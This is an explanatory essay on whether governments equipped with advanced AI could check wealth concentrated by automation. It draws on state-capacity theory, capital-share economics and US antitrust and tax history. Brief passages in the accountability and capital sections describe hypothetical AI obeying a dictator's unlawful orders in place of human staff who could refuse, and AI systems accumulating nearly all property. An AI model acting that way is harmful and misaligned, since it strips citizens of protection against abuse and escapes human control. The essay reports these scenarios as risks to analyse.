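# Could Governments with Advanced AI Check Concentrated Economic Power During Large-Scale Automation?

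## What would it mean for a government to check economic power?

Economic power is concentrated when a few people or firms control enough wealth or productive capacity to shape markets and politics. Large-scale automation, the replacement of human labour by AI and robots across most of the economy, could increase this concentration, because income that now reaches workers as wages would go to whoever owns the machines. One proposed remedy is for governments to use advanced AI themselves to tax, regulate and supervise private wealth more closely than any government has managed before. However, this could also make governments harder for citizens to control.

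Suppose that in some country, AI systems and robots do nearly all the work. A few hundred people own the companies that run them, along with most of the data centres, factories and land. Other citizens own little, and nobody needs to hire them, so a strike would not hurt the owners. The tax office, the competition authority and the courts have AI as good as the owners' own. To check economic power, this government must be able to make the owners pay a tax or sell a company even when they resist. It must also never let them write the rules that bind them, though it need not make fortunes equal.

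### Two kinds of state power

The answer depends first on state capacity, which is a government's ability to collect taxes, gather information, enforce law and otherwise carry out its decisions. Political scientists often measure it by tax revenue as a share of national income. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) reports that this share runs from close to 50% in western and northern Europe to under 10% in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa. The measure is crude for this purpose, because a government could collect half of national income, mostly from wages, and still take very little from the largest fortunes.

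Much of this literature builds on a distinction that the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, drew between two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that the people at the top of the state can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. A Chinese emperor had a great deal of it, since in principle he owned the whole country and could do as he liked with anyone in it. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out political decisions across the whole territory. Here the emperor was weak, and a modern democracy is strong. It taxes income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and it keeps records on everyone, yet its leaders cannot simply kill or expropriate their enemies. Combining the two gives Mann's four types of state:

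| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

AI in government would mainly add infrastructural power, which would move a state to the right in this table. The fear is that it would also move the state down, by adding despotic power. Mann thought the two kinds of power could vary independently, but he expected that in practice a state able to reach further into society would be more likely to gain despotic power over individuals and perhaps over marginal groups.

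He also wrote that capitalist democracies are strong towards individuals and weaker groups but "feeble in relation to dominant groups". Their politicians and officials can do little to overturn the distribution of power in society without "the backing of a formidable social movement". If he is right, the proposed remedy may fall short, because a government could become far better at finding out what every household earns and remain as weak as before against its richest citizens. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* points out that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but also gives firms and civil society groups channels for contesting what the state does.

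### The levers

Governments have several main levers over private wealth. Taxation takes a share of income, profits, assets or inheritances. Competition law lets authorities block mergers, punish the abuse of a dominant position and break up companies. Regulation sets the terms on which a business may operate, through licences, price limits, safety rules and disclosure duties. Ownership makes the state a shareholder or the sole owner. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed state ownership for AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* argues against the idea because political pressure would make government projects slower and more expensive.

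The last lever is force, which includes seizure, imprisonment and milder coercion. In February 2026 the US Secretary of War announced that he was directing his department to designate the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. *The battle for AI sovereignty*, published by the free-market think tank ECAEF, describes the episode as regulatory capture in reverse, with the state capturing a firm whose technology has become critical.

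AI would help more with some of the five levers than with others. The main difficulty in taxing large fortunes is finding out who owns what, through which companies, and what it is worth, so better analysis should help a good deal. Force requires the least information and is the easiest to misuse.

### The affirmative argument

The case for the remedy is easier to test when laid out in steps.

1. Large-scale automation weakens the check that workers have had on owners, because owners no longer need their labour.
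2. AI lowers the cost of finding out what owners hold and do, and of enforcing the law against them.
3. The state already holds legal authority and a monopoly on legitimate force, and private owners hold neither.
4. A state that matches the owners in AI, and has law and force besides, is therefore stronger than they are.

It follows that a state with advanced AI can restrain owners whom workers no longer can.

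The premise about costs has some historical support. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) cites work by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Because railways and the telegraph reached different parts of the country at different times, the economists could separate the effect of the new technology from other causes of growth. They found that the bureaucracy grew where politicians became able to monitor distant officials cheaply. Hammond expects AI to lower monitoring costs again. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives an example closer to private wealth. US tax authorities automate audits of low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, because those returns are simple enough for crude software. More general AI could handle the complicated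 returns of the rich.

But owners can use the same systems to hide their finances. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race in which private actors use AI to build financial structures too opaque for ordinary analysis, while the state uses AI to try to see through them. Mann's history suggests that neither side keeps such an advantage for long. Writing began in Mesopotamia as a tool of the state's temple accountants, and later spread to traders and village priests whose power came to rival that of the empires. Statistics originally served states, and large corporations now depend on them. Mann concluded that almost no technique of power necessarily belongs to the state or to civil society.

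The argument then depends mostly on the premise about law and force, which is a strong one. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay on the slow uptake of AI in the US government, objected to the suggestion that concentration in the AI industry would reduce the government's bargaining power. The reader argued that governments make laws and AI companies do not, so only a company able to overthrow the government would escape them. But legal authority only permits action, and does not determine whether anyone will act or for whose benefit.

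### Three conditions

The argument goes through only if three conditions hold together.

**Capacity.** The government must be able to carry out its decisions, and good AI does not guarantee that. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation of a model that flagged bogus firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the flagged firms did not exist, but the department then followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags. It is also optimistic to assume that the government will have equal access to AI. Federal use in the United States is growing but remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

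The people who run the state must have the **will** to use its capacity against private wealth. They may lack it if the owners finance their campaigns, or if the interests that public bodies are supposed to regulate have come to steer them, which is known as capture. Mann's account gives a further reason for doubt. He argued that states gain room to manoeuvre by playing groups off against one another when all of them need the state and none can capture it, as European monarchs did with feudal and bourgeois interests. Automation could shrink that room. If organised labour loses its economic weight, a government that wants to stand up to the owners has one fewer ally to set against them.

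**Accountability.** Citizens, courts and legislatures must be able to correct or remove those who run the state. Otherwise power passes from a few owners to a few officials, and everyone else has no more control than before. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Rulers have also needed many people to administer the state and put down uprisings, and those people could refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI which obeys a dictator's commands could end that dependence.

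The argument fails if any one of the conditions is missing. A government without capacity passes laws that the owners ignore. A capable government without the will leaves the owners alone, and may use its new tools against people less able to resist. A government that has capacity and will but is not accountable to anyone can restrain the rich, but it can then treat everyone else as it likes. The conditions also affect one another. More capacity makes accountability harder to maintain, and accountability to voters is one of the few forces that could give a government the will to act.

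### The narrow corridor

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, state capacity and accountability can grow together in a "narrow corridor" between two extremes. One extreme is the "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates society. The other is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or provide public services. The state inside the corridor is the "shackled Leviathan", which is strong but under society's control.

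Acemoglu and Robinson's formal model has two players, the elite that controls the state and the society outside it. The elite builds capacity such as tax offices, courts and police, while society builds its ability to organise and act together. Both kinds of capacity are useful in themselves, and both also help their holders compete over who sets policy. Capacity is harder to build below a certain threshold than above it, so small early differences can grow. The state ends up despotic if the elite starts well ahead, and weak if society does. If the two start roughly level, each has to keep investing to avoid falling behind. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place. This race produces the most capable states, because an elite that has already won has little reason to build more capacity.

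The same boost to state power can lift a weak state into the corridor or push a balanced state out of it into despotism, depending on how strong society is at the time. Other shocks also affect countries differently. In the interview *James Robinson*, Robinson told Nick Spencer that the collapse of the Soviet empire moved Poland into the corridor, because the Solidarity movement had organised its citizens, but left Russia outside, because its security apparatus was too strong and its civil society unorganised. Giving every government the same AI should therefore have very different results from country to country. Automation makes the balance harder to hold, since it could take away society's best weapon, the strike, while AI strengthens the state.

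Bullock and colleagues apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every decision-making task. They see two ways a society could leave the corridor. In the despotic failure, the state uses AGI for surveillance and control, replaces officials who have discretion with centralised systems, and can enforce the law against even the smallest infraction. In the absent failure, AGI spreads faster among private actors than through government, and the state loses legitimacy and the ability to govern. Hammond's earlier essay leaned towards the second outcome for liberal democracies. He argued that constitutional rights limit what a government may do with AI, while private bodies face fewer limits and adopt it sooner. His example is a near-perfect lie detector, which the Fifth Amendment would keep out of a criminal trial but which an employer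 could use on staff without their knowledge.

The theory fits concentrated wealth less neatly than it first appears to. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite is whoever controls the state, and society is everyone else. A billionaire who owns a tenth of the automated economy could belong to either. If he has captured the government, he is part of the elite, and more state capacity only helps him. Otherwise the model counts him as part of society and treats his strength as a check on the state, even though it does nothing for ordinary citizens. Catalyst's *Book Review* of *The Narrow Corridor* complains more generally that the book never properly defines society, and adds that the balance is unsustainable because citizens must keep pace with a growing state forever. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by treating people, the state, enterprises and AI systems as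 four separate holders of power.

Acemoglu and Robinson object to restraining one powerful actor by creating another. Their slides for a World Bank lecture, *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, retell the Sumerian story of Gilgamesh, a king who built a splendid city and abused everyone in it. The citizens appealed to heaven, and the god Anu created a double, Enkidu, to match him. Acemoglu and Robinson call this impractical and ask, "Who will control Enkidu?" In the epic, the two become friends. A government using AI to check owners who also have AI would be in Enkidu's position. Their own solution is for citizens to organise more whenever the state takes on more, which they concede is "easier said than done".

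### The main camps

Writers disagree about which failure to fear most and whom to trust to prevent it. Data & Society (2026) argues that critics of the US government's use of power over the AI industry should try to redirect that power, not retreat from it. Some expect the state to prevail regardless. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* questions the assumption that governments would let an AI company gain control over them. Hammond wants governments to bring AI into their own operations before private actors outgrow them. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* treats nationalisation as a serious option because it considers even a private oligopoly in AI unacceptable, whereas the Washington Examiner argues that the government should not build or own AI at all. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*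 (2025) proposes a counterweight outside the state, with people bargaining collectively over the information that AI companies need. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* treats the government itself as the main concern, because its military, police and intelligence services may soon have no human staff left to refuse an unlawful order.

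## Why might automation concentrate wealth?

The income from producing goods and services goes either to workers, as pay and benefits, or to the owners of capital, as profits, interest and rent. Economists call these the labour share and the capital share. Capital means everything productive apart from labour, including machines, buildings, software and land. Almost everyone is able to work, but a small minority owns most of the capital, so incomes usually become more unequal when the capital share rises. How far automation would raise the capital share depends mainly on how well machines can replace people.

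### Why more capital has usually raised wages

A haulage firm with ten drivers and five lorries could double its deliveries by buying five more lorries, but any beyond that would stand idle for lack of drivers. If every haulage firm buys lorries, the firms compete for the same drivers and bid up their pay, while each lorry earns less. The owners as a group can end up with a smaller share of the industry's income than before they invested. Economists call inputs that behave like this gross complements.

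Now suppose that the lorries drive themselves. The twentieth lorry is about as useful as the first, as long as there are goods to carry, and firms don't have to outbid each other for drivers. As the owners buy more lorries, their share of the income now grows. Lorries and drivers have become gross substitutes, meaning that making either more plentiful raises its share of the income.

The standard way to write this down is the constant-elasticity production function:

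Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms swap one input for the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use σ% more capital per worker. When each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the capital share s is:

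s = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

Dividing by the labour share gives a form that is easier to use:

s/(1 − s) = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and more capital per worker lowers the capital share. If σ is above 1, more capital per worker raises it, and if σ is exactly 1, the shares don't change.

Suppose the capital share s starts at 40%, so that s/(1 − s) is 0.67, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.067 and the capital share to about 6%. If σ = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises to 2.1 and the capital share to about 68%.

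| After a tenfold rise in capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share (from 40%) | 6% | 68% |
| Output per worker | 1.6 times as high | 3.5 times as high |
| Wage | 2.4 times as high | 1.9 times as high |
| Total income of capital owners | down by three quarters | 5.9 times as high |

Wages rise in both columns, so workers need not become poorer in absolute terms even if the capital share rises sharply. But the example keeps the technology fixed. Automation can also raise *a*, as machines take over tasks that only people could do before, and wages can then fall.

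### Piketty's spiral

In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or there is a shock such as a major war. The rich save more of their income than the poor, and they earn higher returns on what they save. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

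Piketty's spiral needs an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, because otherwise the rich drive down their own returns as they accumulate capital. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which robustly found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. They add that the capital share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, which would be a strange coincidence if capital could easily replace labour. If machines could already do without workers, capital could multiply by itself and every invention would permanently speed up growth, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. Piketty's evidence for an elasticity above 1 was that capital's share dipped instead of rising in mid-20th-century Britain and France, when capital was unusually scarce. Trammell and Patel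 attribute this dip to heavy regulation of capital in those years, among other possible causes.

They forecast that the elasticity will pass 1 once AI and robots can do all work, in the sense that every good has a machine-made version that buyers accept as a close substitute, even if some people still work. After that, who owns capital matters far more than it does today.

Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient to describe current inequality in the United States. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and they estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. About half the wealth of poorer Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't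 help build or run robots.

If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise towards 0.75 as the capital share approached 100%. Trammell and Patel expect it to exceed that because the poor hold houses while the rich hold companies, and give 0.95 as an illustration. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would stop growing there only if everybody then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If one fortune grows by 8% a year and another by 5%, the ratio of the first to the second roughly quadruples in fifty years. Large investors can pay for better advice and buy into young private companies that small savers cannot reach. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Trammell and Patel link this rise to the growing importance of assets that outsiders find hard to value, such as secret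 technology, so they expect it to continue. They concede that AI could reverse it by making such assets easier to price or by pooling small savings cheaply.

New founders now become rich in every generation, but that would end if AI systems owned by investors replaced human entrepreneurs. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, combining cheap labour with imported equipment. Trammell and Patel conclude that without a heavy, progressive and worldwide tax on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who are richest when the transition happens, or to their heirs.

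### How high could the capital share go?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), economist Brian Albrecht accepts that easier substitution would raise the capital share but disputes that the share would therefore reach 100%. Even with an elasticity above 1, he argues, capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever, unless machines became perfect substitutes for people. People will keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation and compensates them for postponing consumption, which he estimates requires 3–5% a year. Fast progress makes this harder because a chip loses its value when a better one comes out. With 30% depreciation and 3% for waiting, each new machine would have to return 33% a year, however many machines already existed.

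The production function shows how demanding this condition is. With σ = 2 and a starting capital share of 40%, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below 40% of its starting level. Suppose capital earns 15% a year today before depreciation, and savers need 8% to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting. The return can fall as low as 6%, so accumulation stops when it reaches 8%. By then, capital per worker is about twenty times its present level and the capital share is 75%. For the share to keep climbing, AI would also have to make machines more productive or cheaper to replace.

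Albrecht has a good case against the most extreme forecast. In his middle scenario, capital's share of income settles at 50%, 60% or 70%, and labour still matters. But even that would drastically concentrate economic power. At least half of national income would go to the owners of capital, with ownership as unequal as it is in America now, and those who save most would still pull ahead.

Trammell is less certain than the essay suggests. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he said that the effect of full automation on the overall capital share is ambiguous. People might quickly have all the machine-made goods they want and spend the rest of their money on services they value because a human provides them. The other guest, the economist Alex Imas, described an experiment in which people bid much more real money for a one-off art print made by a person than for one made by AI. When they heard that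 there would be 500 copies, their bids for the human print fell sharply, while their bids for the AI print did not change. Trammell still expects the capital share to rise, because automation keeps producing new things to buy. A Mongolian centuries ago might have predicted that people with enough horses and yurts would spend all their extra money on singers, without foreseeing the goods that were later invented. Trammell also noted that nothing has yet been automated along its whole supply chain. Even for US computers and electronics, the capital share is only around 50% once the labour that went into the parts and machines is counted.

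Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in *Dos Capital*. He agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but doubts that humans would still own the capital in a world with such capable AI, or that property claims of any size would be respected forever. If AI systems could own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it. This objection weakens the original essay as a forecast for distant centuries. It matters less for the next few decades, when governments would have to act, because courts and police would presumably still enforce ownership.

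### Would AI companies keep the gains?

A few AI companies could also take most of the income from automation. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Training a model costs a great deal but producing each answer costs little, so the firm with the most customers can spread its training costs over the most sales.

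Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a considerably better model for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the cost of the research behind it. A company that pays for a lead can therefore charge high prices only briefly before cheaper models catch up. Goldstein and Salib also argue that user data no longer drives progress, because companies now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems in virtual environments. A large customer base is therefore less of an advantage than it is in social media.

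Goldstein and Salib sketch a possible 2045 in which the world economy has grown to $672 trillion a year and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the level of a grocery chain, so together they make $400 billion in profit, or 0.06% of world output. Goldstein and Salib think wealth inequality might then be lower than it is today.

Wealth could still concentrate even if AI companies earn thin margins. If an AI company keeps 1% of its revenue, most of the other 99% goes to the suppliers of its chips, data centres and electricity. In an automated economy those suppliers would employ few people, so most of the money would reach their owners. Trammell and Patel's argument does not depend on monopoly, because owners earn a return on capital in competitive markets too. Goldstein and Salib cover only the market for models, and they acknowledge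 that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how likely that is. The index adds up the squared market shares of all firms and equals 10,000 when a market has only one seller. US authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

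| Step in the AI supply chain | Index, July 2026 | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

One firm also supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, which by itself implies an index of at least 7,400. The figure for models is the least reliable in the table because it comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to different models and does not cover companies that buy directly from a developer. Still, the difference between models and chips is too large for this omission to explain. The difference supports Goldstein and Salib's view of models and suggests that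 the firms best placed to charge monopoly prices are those that make the equipment. Market concentration does not by itself concentrate wealth, since millions of savers could in principle own a monopoly, but with shares distributed as they are, its profits would go mostly to the rich.

### What has happened so far

US workers' share of income was at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9% in early 2000, and the series goes back to 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). A separate Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since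 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits meanwhile reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

AI cannot explain most of this decline. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the Bureau's measure was already down to between 54% and 57% for most of the period since 2010. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, according to the Reuters report *Fed's Barr* (2026). He thought the gains could spread widely if competition made AI cheap, or go mainly to the owners of a few winning companies.

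Machines replacing workers may not have caused the earlier fall in the labour share. One study that Akimitsu reviews links the fall to the growth of a few highly profitable "superstar" firms. Another finds that the labour share and the return to capital fell together while pure profits, the money left after paying for labour and capital, rose. That pattern suggests market power more than machines replacing workers. Imas told Patel that some economists doubt the share fell at all, because statisticians changed their accounting methods. Although the record low is a measurement, the claim that AI will push the share much lower is still a projection from models like the one above.

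The largest fortunes have grown too. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared them with those of the Gilded Age, the period of rapid industrial growth in the late 19th-century United States. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was then worth about 2% of US GDP. The same fraction today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei expects AI to produce fortunes in the trillions. The comparison shows the scale of these fortunes, but it measures accumulated wealth against a year's output, so it does not mean that Musk receives 2% of national income. Most of his fortune is also in company shares, whose prices already include investors' hopes for future profits.

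### How wealth becomes political power

Mowshowitz does not mind if other people own galaxies, provided that everyone has plenty, but he worries that enough wealth turns into power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who lists three ways the rich can make this happen: tilting elections, paying bribes for pardons and buying up news media. Graham wrote that he used to be able to say technology billionaires did none of these, but that he had now seen all three.

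Economists have described how concentrated economic power can reinforce itself. In work that Akimitsu cites, Luigi Zingales argues that market power gives a firm both the money to gain political influence and a reason to want it, since favourable rules protect its profits, which then pay for more influence. Acemoglu and Robinson have modelled a related process in which voters win a formal change, such as a wider franchise, and the elite responds by spending more on informal power, so policy hardly changes. In such a system, a government can pass a tax on large fortunes and still collect little from it.

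Owners can also get what they want from governments without spending money on politics. If one company makes a machine that every chip factory needs, a government that wants chips has to consider which policies that company will accept. Investors who can build their next data centre in another country have similar power over any government that wants it built at home. Automation would strengthen the threat to build elsewhere, because a factory that needs no workers can be built almost anywhere.

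Trammell and Patel are fairly hopeful that voters could still prevail. They argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to preserve large rewards for hard work, and the public sees inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Mowshowitz also expects a working democracy to tax or confiscate extreme fortunes, but he questions whether voters would still be in charge once they had lost their economic and military importance.

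## When have states curbed concentrated wealth?

States have restrained very rich people and companies several times since the late 19th century, using different methods. Breaking up a company ends its owners' control of a market but can leave their fortunes untouched. A steep income tax slows a fortune's growth, while a levy on property takes part of the fortune itself. Governments in the United States and Japan used all three methods between 1887 and 1952, with very uneven results.

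### Railroads and Standard Oil

American railroads grew with land grants, public subsidies and almost no regulation. As complaints about discriminatory rates spread in the 1870s, state legislatures began to set maximum rates. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1877, but in 1886 it barred states from regulating rates on traffic that crossed their borders. Congress then passed the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, a compromise that took more than 150 bills and nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The act created the Interstate Commerce Commission and made railroads the first industry subject to federal regulation, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*.

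The commission achieved little for almost two decades. It began by granting the railroads many exemptions, and when it became stricter, the courts usually stopped it. The railroads won fifteen of the sixteen Supreme Court cases on the commission's rate rulings, according to University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. In 1897 the Court decided that the commission had no power to set rates. Justice John Marshall Harlan protested in dissent that the Court had left the commission without authority "to do anything of an effective character", as quoted in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum rates after a hearing, but according to Gordon, in *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*, the act gave no standard for those rates and left the Court to apply its own.

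The economists Glaeser and Shleifer explain the move from lawsuits to regulation in these years as a response to the power of the "robber barons". In their model, anyone can subvert justice by spending enough, and courts are easier to subvert than regulators, especially when wealth is very unequal. The railroads fit this model only partly. A law created a regulator in 1887, but the courts could still overrule it, and the government could not make a railroad charge less until 1906.

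Standard Oil avoided the law by changing its legal form. In 1879 John D. Rockefeller's company began using a voting trust, in which the shareholders of many companies handed their votes to a few trustees. When an Ohio court ordered it to dissolve this arrangement, Standard sold 64 of its companies to 20 others it also owned, according to ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911, Supreme Court Orders Standard Oil Breakup*. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act against monopolies in 1890. By then New Jersey had made it legal for one company to hold shares in others, and in 1899 Standard reorganised itself as a holding company, as Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues recount in *The Great Pyramids of America* (2013).

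President Theodore Roosevelt's Justice Department brought charges against Standard Oil under the Sherman Act in 1906. It won after a 15-month trial, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the company's break-up into 34 companies, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*. The prosecution had several sources of support. Lamoreaux (2019) argues in *The Problem of Bigness* that Americans had always feared the political dangers of very large companies as well as their high prices. Reksulak and Shughart (2012) trace the case in *Tarring the Trust* to an alliance of business rivals whom Rockefeller had hurt.

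Rockefeller's fortune tripled after the break-up of Standard Oil and reached an estimated $1.4 billion by his death in 1937, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *John D. Rockefeller, the Man Who Built America*. Standard's shareholders had received shares in every successor company, so Rockefeller owned the same fraction of the industry as before, now divided among 34 companies. *Titan Agonistes* (2004) found no statistically significant unusual returns for shareholders around the main events of the case, and concludes that investors expected the remedy to fail. It is also unclear how much the break-up increased competition. New oil fields and new rivals had already cut Standard's share of refining from as much as 90% to under 70%, as the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* points out.

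### Taxes in the world wars

The United States introduced its modern income tax in 1913 with a top rate of 7%. The top rate reached 77% in 1918 and 94% in 1944. The federal estate tax began in 1916 with a top rate of 10%, which Congress had raised to 77% by 1941. Other countries that fought the world wars also raised tax rates on their richest citizens far above 1910 levels.

Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mobilisation for mass war produced steep taxes on the rich, and that most accounts give too much credit to the spread of the vote and the rise of workers' parties. The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their later book *Taxing the Rich*, describes the fairness arguments they found in tax debates. Opponents of steep taxes usually say that the state should treat everyone equally. Supporters can reply that a dollar means less to someone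 earning $10 million than to someone earning $10,000, or that the rich owe compensation for advantages the state has given them.

Scheve and Stasavage think the compensation argument is the one that wins majorities, and that mass war made it persuasive. The state was conscripting young men, most of them poor, while older and richer people stayed at home and some profited from war contracts. Higher taxes on the rich seemed a fair way to make up for what the state took from conscripts, who gave their labour and sometimes their lives.

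In the United States and France, the share of income going to the richest 0.1% fell during the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War, and by the 1960s it was about 2% in both countries, according to *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886–2005* (Moriguchi and Saez, 2010). Tax was one cause, but inflation, wartime controls and the Depression also reduced income from capital.

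### The New Deal and the holding companies

In the 1920s, a few groups came to control most of America's electricity through pyramids of companies. Suppose a family spends $1 million on just over half the shares of a company worth nearly $2 million. That company puts all its money into just over half of another worth nearly $4 million, and the pattern repeats. By the fourth company, the family controls almost $16 million of assets with its $1 million. Borrowing and non-voting shares let the same money control much more. In 1931, people holding common stock worth less than 1% of total assets controlled five of these groups, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff history from the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

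Between 1929 and 1932, sixteen utility holding company groups generated 76.4% of the electricity from private utilities. The parent companies charged their local utilities for engineering and management, sometimes at profits of over 300%, and customers paid for these charges through their bills. State regulators could do little because the groups crossed state borders. Then the Depression exposed how much the groups had borrowed, and 53 utility holding companies went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936.

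President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to abolish most utility holding companies. By 1935 he had an unusually strong case, because the Federal Trade Commission had spent seven years investigating the industry and filled 101 volumes with its findings. The most controversial part of his bill was the "death sentence", which would limit each group to one connected regional system and remove unnecessary layers of companies. Thousands of protest telegrams reached Congress. Senator Hugo Black's committee then proved that more than 14,000 of them came from eleven locations, and that lobbyists had paid for nearly all of these and signed citizens' names at random. According to *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*, the exposure helped a compromise version pass.

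Enforcing the law then took seventeen years. The utilities challenged it in court, and the SEC deliberately delayed the litigation until at least one hostile Supreme Court justice had retired, as the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* explains. The agency also first defended the registration requirement and put off a ruling on the "death sentence" provision. The SEC began proceedings against the largest groups in 1940, won the constitutional argument in 1946 and had largely finished by 1952.

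The share of electric utilities that belonged to a holding company fell from 86% in 1935 to 40.8% in 1955, according to *The 'Death Sentence,' Organizations, and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2014). The share with more than two layers of companies above them fell from 64% to 2.3%. Groups whose utilities were far apart had to sell more of them, regardless of quality, so Pérez-González could separate the effect of independence from the effect of a utility's quality. In these preliminary results, utilities that became independent were more productive and more profitable. Those that left groups that had fought the law in court also cut their prices.

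Mahoney (2012) found in *The Public Utility Pyramids* that share prices in both the holding companies and their subsidiaries fell when the bill became more likely to pass, which suggests that ordinary shareholders had benefited from the pyramids. Both findings could be right. Some of the profit investors expected to lose may have come from overcharging customers, and investors could not yet know how well the independent companies would do.

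Roosevelt's reforms went well beyond utilities. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 made banks choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities, and J.P. Morgan's bank gave up underwriting. Kandel and colleagues estimate that the wider Morgan group's revenues were about 6.5% of US GDP in 1932, roughly 1.5 times the share of the largest American corporation at the time of their study. By 1950, the group no longer existed. During the 1940s, the share of US corporate assets belonging to business groups fell from more than 40% to about 10%, and family-controlled groups were the most likely to disappear.

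The utility law cannot explain all of this, since most of the groups that disappeared were in other industries. Kandel and colleagues also point to a new tax on dividends paid from one company to another, which applied at every layer of a pyramid. Economists dispute how much that tax mattered. Kandel and colleagues conclude that no single measure would have been enough, and that the reforms worked because they came together and because political hostility to big business lasted for years.

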